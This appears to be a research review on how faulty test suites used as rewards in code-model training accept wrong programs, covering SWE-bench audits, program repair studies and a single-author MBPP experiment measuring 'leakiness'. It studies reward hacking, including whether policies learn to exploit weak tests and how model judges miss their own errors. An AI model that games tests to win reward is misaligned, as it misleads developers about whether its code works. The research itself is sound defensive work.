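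Faulty tests of this kind were one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Rajan cites OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of failed tasks had flawed tests. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of all 500. The share among the other 362 tasks is probably much lower, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail often. An audit of passing patches would miss these tasks, and an audit of failures misses tests that are too loose.

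*SWEPatchTest* measures how often test suites accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones, using 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks. Twelve combinations of model and agent each wrote a suite for every task from the issue description. The suites written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches, the highest share, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's suites were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. In the best result, suites failed on the original buggy code, passed on the reference and classified every other patch correctly for 9.2% of tasks.

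Suppose these averages held for every task and 30% of the patches from a policy in training were correct. By the formula, at most 35% of the patches that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be wrong, compared with at most 44% for Claude Opus 4.8's. But Sol's stricter tests would also reject half of the correct patches, so only 15% of all submissions would be both correct and rewarded, compared with 23% under Opus's tests.

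One of the benchmark's examples is a setting for the web server Caddy that lists the network addresses it should use. GPT-5.6 Sol's test passed on the reference, but it rejected a patch labelled correct because it required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't require. It also accepted a patch labelled incorrect because it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check. The issue mentions neither point, so some of the measured errors are disagreements over how to read an incomplete specification. The labels come from the official tests, so a suite also loses credit for rejecting an incorrect patch that those tests wrongly accept. The benchmark tried to limit this by leaving out tasks with weak official tests, using a model's judgement and then a manual review.

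Since no suite is free of such errors, Zhang, Yan and colleagues also change the reward. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction it passes. A correct program that fails one faulty test out of 200 gets about 0.1, which is still more than a program that passes none, but a wrong program that fails one valid test out of 200 gets the same reward.

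### What a clean audit allows

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports tests that accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one in its collection. This result applies only to those solutions. The 3/n rule from differential testing applies here too. If the suite rejects all n wrong programs drawn at random from some population, 3/n is the approximate upper bound on its false-acceptance rate for that population.

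A suite that rejects all 100 wrong programs for a task, the number in the largest CodeContests+ samples, could still have a false-acceptance rate as high as 3%. If 5% of a policy's submissions are correct and the suite accepts 98% of those, up to 37% of the rewarded programs could then be wrong. Lowering that limit to under 10% would require the suite to reject more than 500 wrong programs for the task without accepting any. An average over thousands of tasks can be very precise, but it doesn't show which tasks have suites that accept wrong programs.

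The bound also fails if the auditor used the same wrong programs to improve the suite, because adding a test that rejects each accepted program brings a to 0. A fair estimate needs wrong programs that were not used to write the tests, preferably sampled from the policy that will be trained on the suite.

All the measures described so far depend on the harness accurately reporting what a program did, so they don't cover programs that interfere with the test process.

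## Whether measurements made before training predict what gets rewarded

Developers measure a test suite before training to predict which wrong programs it will reward. Researchers have studied a similar question in automated program repair. A repair tool starts with a buggy program that fails some of its tests and searches for a change, called a patch, that makes every test pass. Like reinforcement learning, the search keeps whatever passes the tests, including patches that break untested behaviour.

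### Repair tools and the suites that guide them

GenProg, an early and widely studied program repair tool, keeps a population of candidate patches. Each patch edits the program near the code that the failing tests execute, either by deleting a statement or by inserting or substituting one copied from elsewhere in the program. GenProg scores each candidate by a weighted count of the tests it passes, recombines and alters the better ones, and stops when a candidate passes every test or time runs out.

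Experiments on ten C programs, from 173 lines to about a million, suggest that better suites lead GenProg to better patches. Researchers drew 14,600 random suites from the programs' own tests, ran GenProg on 142 buggy versions and obtained 3,818 patches. They called a patch unreliable if it failed a test outside the sampled suite that the buggy program had passed. On average, 40% of the patches were unreliable. This share generally fell as statement coverage, branch coverage, mutation score and the number of tests rose. Statement coverage had the strongest association, and mutation score did no better than coverage.

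In a small program called tcas, for example, 62 of the 97 patches (64%) from suites with mutation scores up to 55% were unreliable, compared with 285 (33%) for the 873 suites that scored between 55% and 79%.

Two features of the design probably make the association look stronger than it is. First, the held-out tests came from the same pool as the sampled suites, so a larger suite left fewer tests for a patch to fail, and a suite containing the whole pool would always have an unreliable share of zero. Second, the researchers computed the unreliable share at each score from all the suites with that score or lower. Neighbouring points therefore share most of their data, which smooths out chance variation and tends to push correlations up.

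Motwani, Soto and colleagues found almost no benefit from coverage in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*. They ran four repair tools, GenProg, Par, SimFix and TrpAutoRepair, on Java bugs from Defects4J. They then used EvoSuite to automatically generate a separate set of tests, with the developers' fix as the reference, and measured the quality of each patch as the percentage of these tests that the patched program passed.

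Each of 45 bugs had 25 test suites, built from the developers' tests. Every suite contained all the tests that expose the bug, plus others added at random until statement coverage came close to one of five targets. For one bug, the only test that exposes it covered 18 of the 519 lines in the affected class (3.5%), and the full suite of 246 tests covered 300 (57.8%). The targets for that bug therefore ran from about 14% to 58%.

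The tools produced 9,144 patches from these suites. For each tool, the researchers fitted the equation

quality = constant + b × coverage + s × number of tests

with quality and coverage both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tool | Constant | b (per point of coverage) | s (per test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 94.82 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Par | 91.18 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| SimFix | 98.43 | −0.04 | 0.002 |
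| TrpAutoRepair | 95.80 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |

In these equations, a 50-point increase in coverage is associated with a drop in quality of five points for Par, two for SimFix and one for GenProg, and with no change for TrpAutoRepair. All the coefficients are statistically significant except TrpAutoRepair's coverage coefficient, but coverage and size together explain little of the variation in quality. The paper's text describes GenProg's coverage coefficient as positive in one place, but it is negative in the equation.

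The difference between the C and Java results may come largely from how each experiment scored a patch. On average, 75% of the Java patches failed at least one evaluation test, yet the constants in the equations are above 91. In the Java experiment, a patch that breaks one rarely used behaviour might lose a single point of quality, but the C experiment would have counted it as unreliable. A suite that prevents such failures would improve the C measure a lot and the Java measure very little.

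Other differences could also matter. Motwani and colleagues measured coverage on the buggy version of the program, which can differ from coverage of the correct one. Their equations also pool patches for many bugs without a term for each bug. If classes that are easy to cover happen to have bugs that are hard to repair well, coverage will appear to lower patch quality even if it does no harm, which would explain the negative signs.

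The origin of the tests mattered more than their coverage. In most comparisons, Motwani and colleagues got better patches from developer-written tests than from EvoSuite's. EvoSuite generated its tests from the fixed program, and for 31 of 68 bugs they did not expose the bug. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (Motwani, 2021), a summary of doctoral work that includes the Java study, still concludes that better suites could improve patches. It proposes, among other things, generating tests from written specifications, which can describe behaviour that the existing tests miss.

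These experiments studied program repair tools, which search for a patch to one bug at a time. A policy in training attempts the same tasks repeatedly, and each reward makes the rewarded program more likely. A measure that predicts little in repair could therefore still matter in training, or vice versa.

### Sampling a model's mistakes before training it

After auditing suites for loose tests, Rajan proposed a follow-up experiment that would train on the loose suites and on repaired ones with the same computing budget. Zhang ran a version of it on MBPP. Two sets of training runs used the same 250 tasks, random seeds and settings, and differed only in the reward. One set rewarded programs for passing MBPP's original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the tests that MBPP+ adds, without using the original tests.

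The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code-writing model. Each set had five runs of 400 GRPO steps, with groups of eight programs. Zhang then repeated the procedure with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang fixed the main analyses and their thresholds in writing before seeing the data they applied to, so those results are less likely to come from a lucky choice among many possible analyses.

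Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran each one on both sets of tests. The score for a task is

leakiness = samples that pass the original tests but fail the added ones / samples that pass the original tests

If ten of the 16 samples pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the added ones, leakiness is 0.4, regardless of the other six. Leakiness therefore estimates the share of accepted programs that are wrong, as judged by the added tests, rather than the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. This is useful for forecasting rewards because the estimate already reflects how often the model gets the task right.

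During training on the original tests, some rewards went to programs that fail the added tests. These rewards are disputed, because the added tests may themselves be wrong. Across the 216 tasks with enough rewarded programs to analyse, the share of a task's rewards that were disputed had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its leakiness (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85). After adjusting for task difficulty, the correlation was 0.79. It was higher, at 0.92, among the 73 tasks with some leakiness, so it does not come only from the difference between those tasks and the roughly two thirds with a leakiness of zero.

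On the 77 training tasks with leakiness above zero, 45.9% of the rewards were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Those 173 include 21 tasks that the audit could not score because none of the 16 samples passed the original tests.

| Model | Rank correlation with leakiness | Gap in disputed share, flagged minus other tasks | Disputed rewards confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
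| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

The audit and the training count agree partly because they use the same tasks and the same judge, and because training starts from the model that supplied the audited programs. If an added test wrongly rejects correct programs, it raises both numbers for that task. The result is still useful because the hardest requirement for a measurement made before training is that its wrong programs resemble those the policy later submits, and here they did, at least for 400 steps.

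Leakiness for the same task correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between the three models, so a developer could learn something useful about a model by auditing an earlier or smaller one. However, all three models are small and may share mistakes that a much stronger model doesn't make.

### How far 16 samples go

The median task with a leakiness of zero had 14 samples that passed the original tests. Even if none of 14 accepted programs is wrong, the 95% upper confidence bound on the wrong share is 19%. The measurement is less reliable on hard tasks, where few samples pass. For each of the three models, one task had zero leakiness before training but a disputed share above one half during training. The untrained models had passed the original tests on those tasks in only one, four and one of 16 samples, so the audit had almost no accepted programs to judge.

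Programs written during training can serve as a larger sample. They revealed disputed rewards on 74 tasks that had passed as clean in the first audit. But these tasks added very little to the total, because the audit had already found nearly all the test suites with large gaps.

About half of the disputed rewards came from 18 tasks. A developer with little time could inspect those tasks first, and would need to check the added tests as well as the original ones.

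### Which of the rewarded programs were wrong

Zhang classified all 2,821 disputed programs from the main model's runs under written rules for each task, and confirmed 1,342 (47.6%) as wrong. The 95% interval is wide (36% to 61%) because disputed programs cluster in a few tasks, and one ruling can decide dozens of programs.

Most of the others failed because of a defect in the added tests or in how the harness ran them. Some of the reference solutions behind the MBPP+ tests are wrong. One task is to find the longest run of capital letters in a string. Its reference overwrites the best length instead of keeping the maximum, so it returns 0 for "Aaa" when the answer is 1. This error gives 48 of the task's 102 added tests the wrong expected answer. In another task, programs should ignore names that start with a lowercase letter, but the reference also requires every later letter to be lowercase,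 so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 tests.

Some disputes have no right answer. One task is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance, and an added test uses an empty string, which the task description doesn't cover. Of the 81 disputed programs on this task, 60 failed only that test. On another task, correct but slow programs ran out of time on the added tests' large inputs.

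The confirmed share depends on how hard someone looks for such excuses. It fell from 69% under the first set of rules to 60% and then 48%, and each new rule could only lower it. The 62.8% for Llama-3.2-1B comes from a less thorough review, so it isn't good evidence that this model earned more rewards for wrong code.

Even so, a substantial number of rewards went to wrong programs. If the 47.6% applied equally to the 77 flagged tasks, about 22% of the rewards on those tasks would have gone to programs confirmed as wrong. The stricter reward also had gaps, since about 1.25% of the programs it rewarded in the three models' main runs failed the original tests.

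### The effect on tasks outside training

Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher in the runs rewarded by the original tests than in those rewarded by the added tests. To see whether this reflected a difference in ability, Zhang tested both sets of models on 292 tasks they had not trained on (128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval) and graded every solution with the added tests.

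After 400 steps, the models trained on the stricter reward led by 0.20 points. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest tolerable. The held-out scoring uses the same kind of tests as the stricter reward, so it should if anything favour the models trained on that reward, which makes the small gap more convincing.

The gap looks less negligible when compared with the gain from training. Both sets of models improved by only about two points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The 1.5-point margin would be about three quarters of it, which is a lenient threshold for calling loose tests harmless. The experiment supports the claim that loose tests did not ruin a short training run, but it is weaker evidence that they did no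 harm.

An average over all tasks could also hide damage on tasks with loose test suites. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with leakiness above zero, the models trained on the stricter reward scored 1.60 points higher (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), while the gap was close to zero on the other 81. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap. For the DeepSeek model, the gap was 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

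### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

A policy could receive disputed rewards by learning which tests are weak and writing programs that exploit them, or by continuing to make its usual mistakes, some of which the test suite rewards. Zhang's evidence favours the second explanation.

If the policy were learning to exploit the tests, the disputed share of its rewards should grow. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zhang then trained the DeepSeek and Llama models in new 800-step runs, three with each reward, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is more informative, because the Llama runs varied so much that a four-point rise would have gone undetected about 63% of the time.

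The models also made the same mistakes before training. Zhang picked 11 tasks with persistent disputed rewards, each with a characteristic wrong output, and sampled new programs from the untrained models. On nine of the 11 tasks, this output was at least as common as after training among programs that passed the original tests and failed the added ones. Among all the sampled programs, these outputs were less common than after training. Training thus made the mistakes more frequent by rewarding them, without changing what they were.

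The policy also did not settle on one successful trick. In the task with the most persistent disputed rewards, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different. They were ordinary attempts that contained errors, and a search of the disputed programs found no sign of code written to cheat the tests.

A further limit is that each task came up only about three times per run, judging by the published counts. The 2,821 disputed programs were 8.82% of those written in the five runs, which implies about 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups of eight, spread over 250 tasks. A policy has little opportunity to learn the weakness of a particular suite in three visits, so the absence of learned exploitation after 400 or even 800 steps is weak evidence about a run that visits each task a hundred times.

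### Persistent errors and random errors

A wrong program can persist without the policy learning anything about the tests. Suppose a policy answers a task correctly 40% of the time. Another 6% of the time it writes one particular wrong program, which the suite always accepts, and the remaining 54% of the time it writes other wrong programs, which the suite always rejects. Assume that each program's probability grows in proportion to its current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average.

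The correct programs and the accepted wrong one all get a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and the ratio of correct to wrong stays at 40 to 6. When the policy passes every time, 6/46 or 13% of its answers are wrong, the same share as among accepted programs at the start.

Now suppose instead that the suite accepts any wrong program at random, 10% of the time. The wrong share among accepted programs again starts at 13%. But this time wrong programs earn an average reward of 0.1 against 1 for correct ones. With c again the share of correct answers, and t and a the pass rates of correct and wrong ones,

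rate of change of c = c(1 − c)(t − a)

With t = 1 and a = 0.1, c rises until the wrong programs have almost disappeared.

Both suites start with t − a = 0.9. This difference, called the Youden index, is central to a theoretical analysis of noisy rewards by Rad and colleagues (2026). According to Zhang's summary, wrong behaviour spreads when the index is negative and dies out when it is positive. Averaged over tasks, the index for MBPP's original tests is well above zero. But an average doesn't distinguish between the two suites above, and training removes the wrong answers only with the second. With the first, a rises towards 1 during training, because the rejected programs disappear and the accepted one remains.

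The calculation ignores learning that transfers between tasks, which could remove some accepted mistakes. But it matches two of Zhang's observations, that the disputed share stayed about constant and that the mistakes were there from the start. In about 12% of the main model's groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the added tests, so any positive GRPO score went to a disputed program.

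Other experiments also suggest that the pattern of errors matters. Zhang cites one in which Plesner and colleagues (2026) flipped rewards at random, with new flips on every attempt, and found little damage with up to 15% of them wrong. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026), systematic false acceptances did much more damage, from stalling training early to collapsing it completely, and the overall error rate didn't predict how much. Egashira and colleagues planted those errors, however, and a policy may find it harder to discover and repeat the accidental errors in MBPP's tests.

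### Larger models and harder problems

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on contest problems, rewarding only programs that passed every test within the time limit. They warn that accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones both obscure the training signal. To avoid both, they removed problems that have several valid answers or need a special judge, and chose tests with difficult edge cases and inputs near the size limits.

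They also ran a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, eight times on each problem and discarded any problem it never solved, which left 8,520. This should remove many problems whose tests reject correct programs, since those look impossible to solve. It doesn't filter out problems whose tests accept wrong programs, because such tests make a problem look easier and more likely to stay in the dataset.

Their warning is consistent with the small gap in the MBPP experiment, which covers functions of a few lines, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and very few visits to each task. Contest problems give wrong programs more ways to pass, for example by giving correct answers but running far too slowly, as with the tree whose nodes form a chain. Stronger models also make different mistakes. Zhang cites reports that the pressure to exploit tests grows with the length of the task, and makes no claims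 beyond the experiment's scale.

The study is a preprint by one author, who discloses that language models ran the analyses and drafted the text. The author ruled on each disputed program and published the plans, including two failed attempts to check the labels on a small sample. Replication by another group would be more informative than further statistics on the same runs.

### A stricter judge for the audit

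The audit requires a second, stricter test suite. MBPP already had one, but a developer with new tasks would have to write it, and might then prefer to use it as the reward, as in the second set of runs. The audit is most useful when the stricter tests are too slow to run on every program during training, or when the developer can write them for only some tasks and needs to choose which.

A strong language model that reads the programs could replace the second suite. Zhang asked models to tell confirmed wrong programs from correct ones without running them, and measured their AUC, the chance that a model rates a random wrong program as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On programs from the DeepSeek and Llama runs, GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. Ranking programs by length alone gave 0.63 to 0.67.

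The judges did much worse on their own mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on programs it had written, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.64 on its own. Another judge did no better on the same programs, so familiarity with the code doesn't seem to be the cause. A strong model's wrong programs are probably harder to spot by reading. A judge that reads code may therefore be able to audit a small policy but fail as the policy approaches the judge's ability, which is when a developer would most want help.

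Zhang compared leakiness and task difficulty as predictors of disputed rewards and found that difficulty added almost nothing. The main analysis didn't include coverage or mutation score, so it doesn't show whether either would have flagged the same 77 tasks. A comparison would be simple to run, because Zhang published the leakiness score of every task and the programs from training. Someone could compute both measures for the original tests on each reference solution, then rank the tasks by each of the three scores and check which ranking best matches the confirmed wrong rewards. Running a few dozen mutants per task on three tests would take less work than the audit, which needed 4,000 sampled programs.

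Unlike coverage and mutation score, leakiness is high only if the model often writes wrong programs that pass the tests. If the tests miss a mutant unlike anything the model writes, the mutation score falls, but the model gets no wrong reward as a result. That is a reason to sample programs from the model when it is available, and to use mutants or coverage when the developer must prepare the tasks before knowing which model will train on them.

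### Mutation score as a reward for test writers

Developers can also use the mutation score as a training target, as MIST-RL does for its test-writing model. Whether the resulting test suites are better at telling correct programs from wrong ones depends on how much reward the model can earn without making the suites better at this.

Once the writer has produced suite B for the leap-year function, no non-equivalent mutants remain to kill, so it gets no reward for adding the tests that would reject the lookup or the program with 200 in place of 400.

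The writer could also replace the test for 2000 with one that expects True for the year −400. The reward is the same because the new test kills the same three mutants: −400 is divisible by 400 and by 100 but not by 401. But the specification starts at year 1, so a correct program that raises an error for negative years would fail the new test. Running the test on the reference would not reveal the problem, because the reference returns True for −400.
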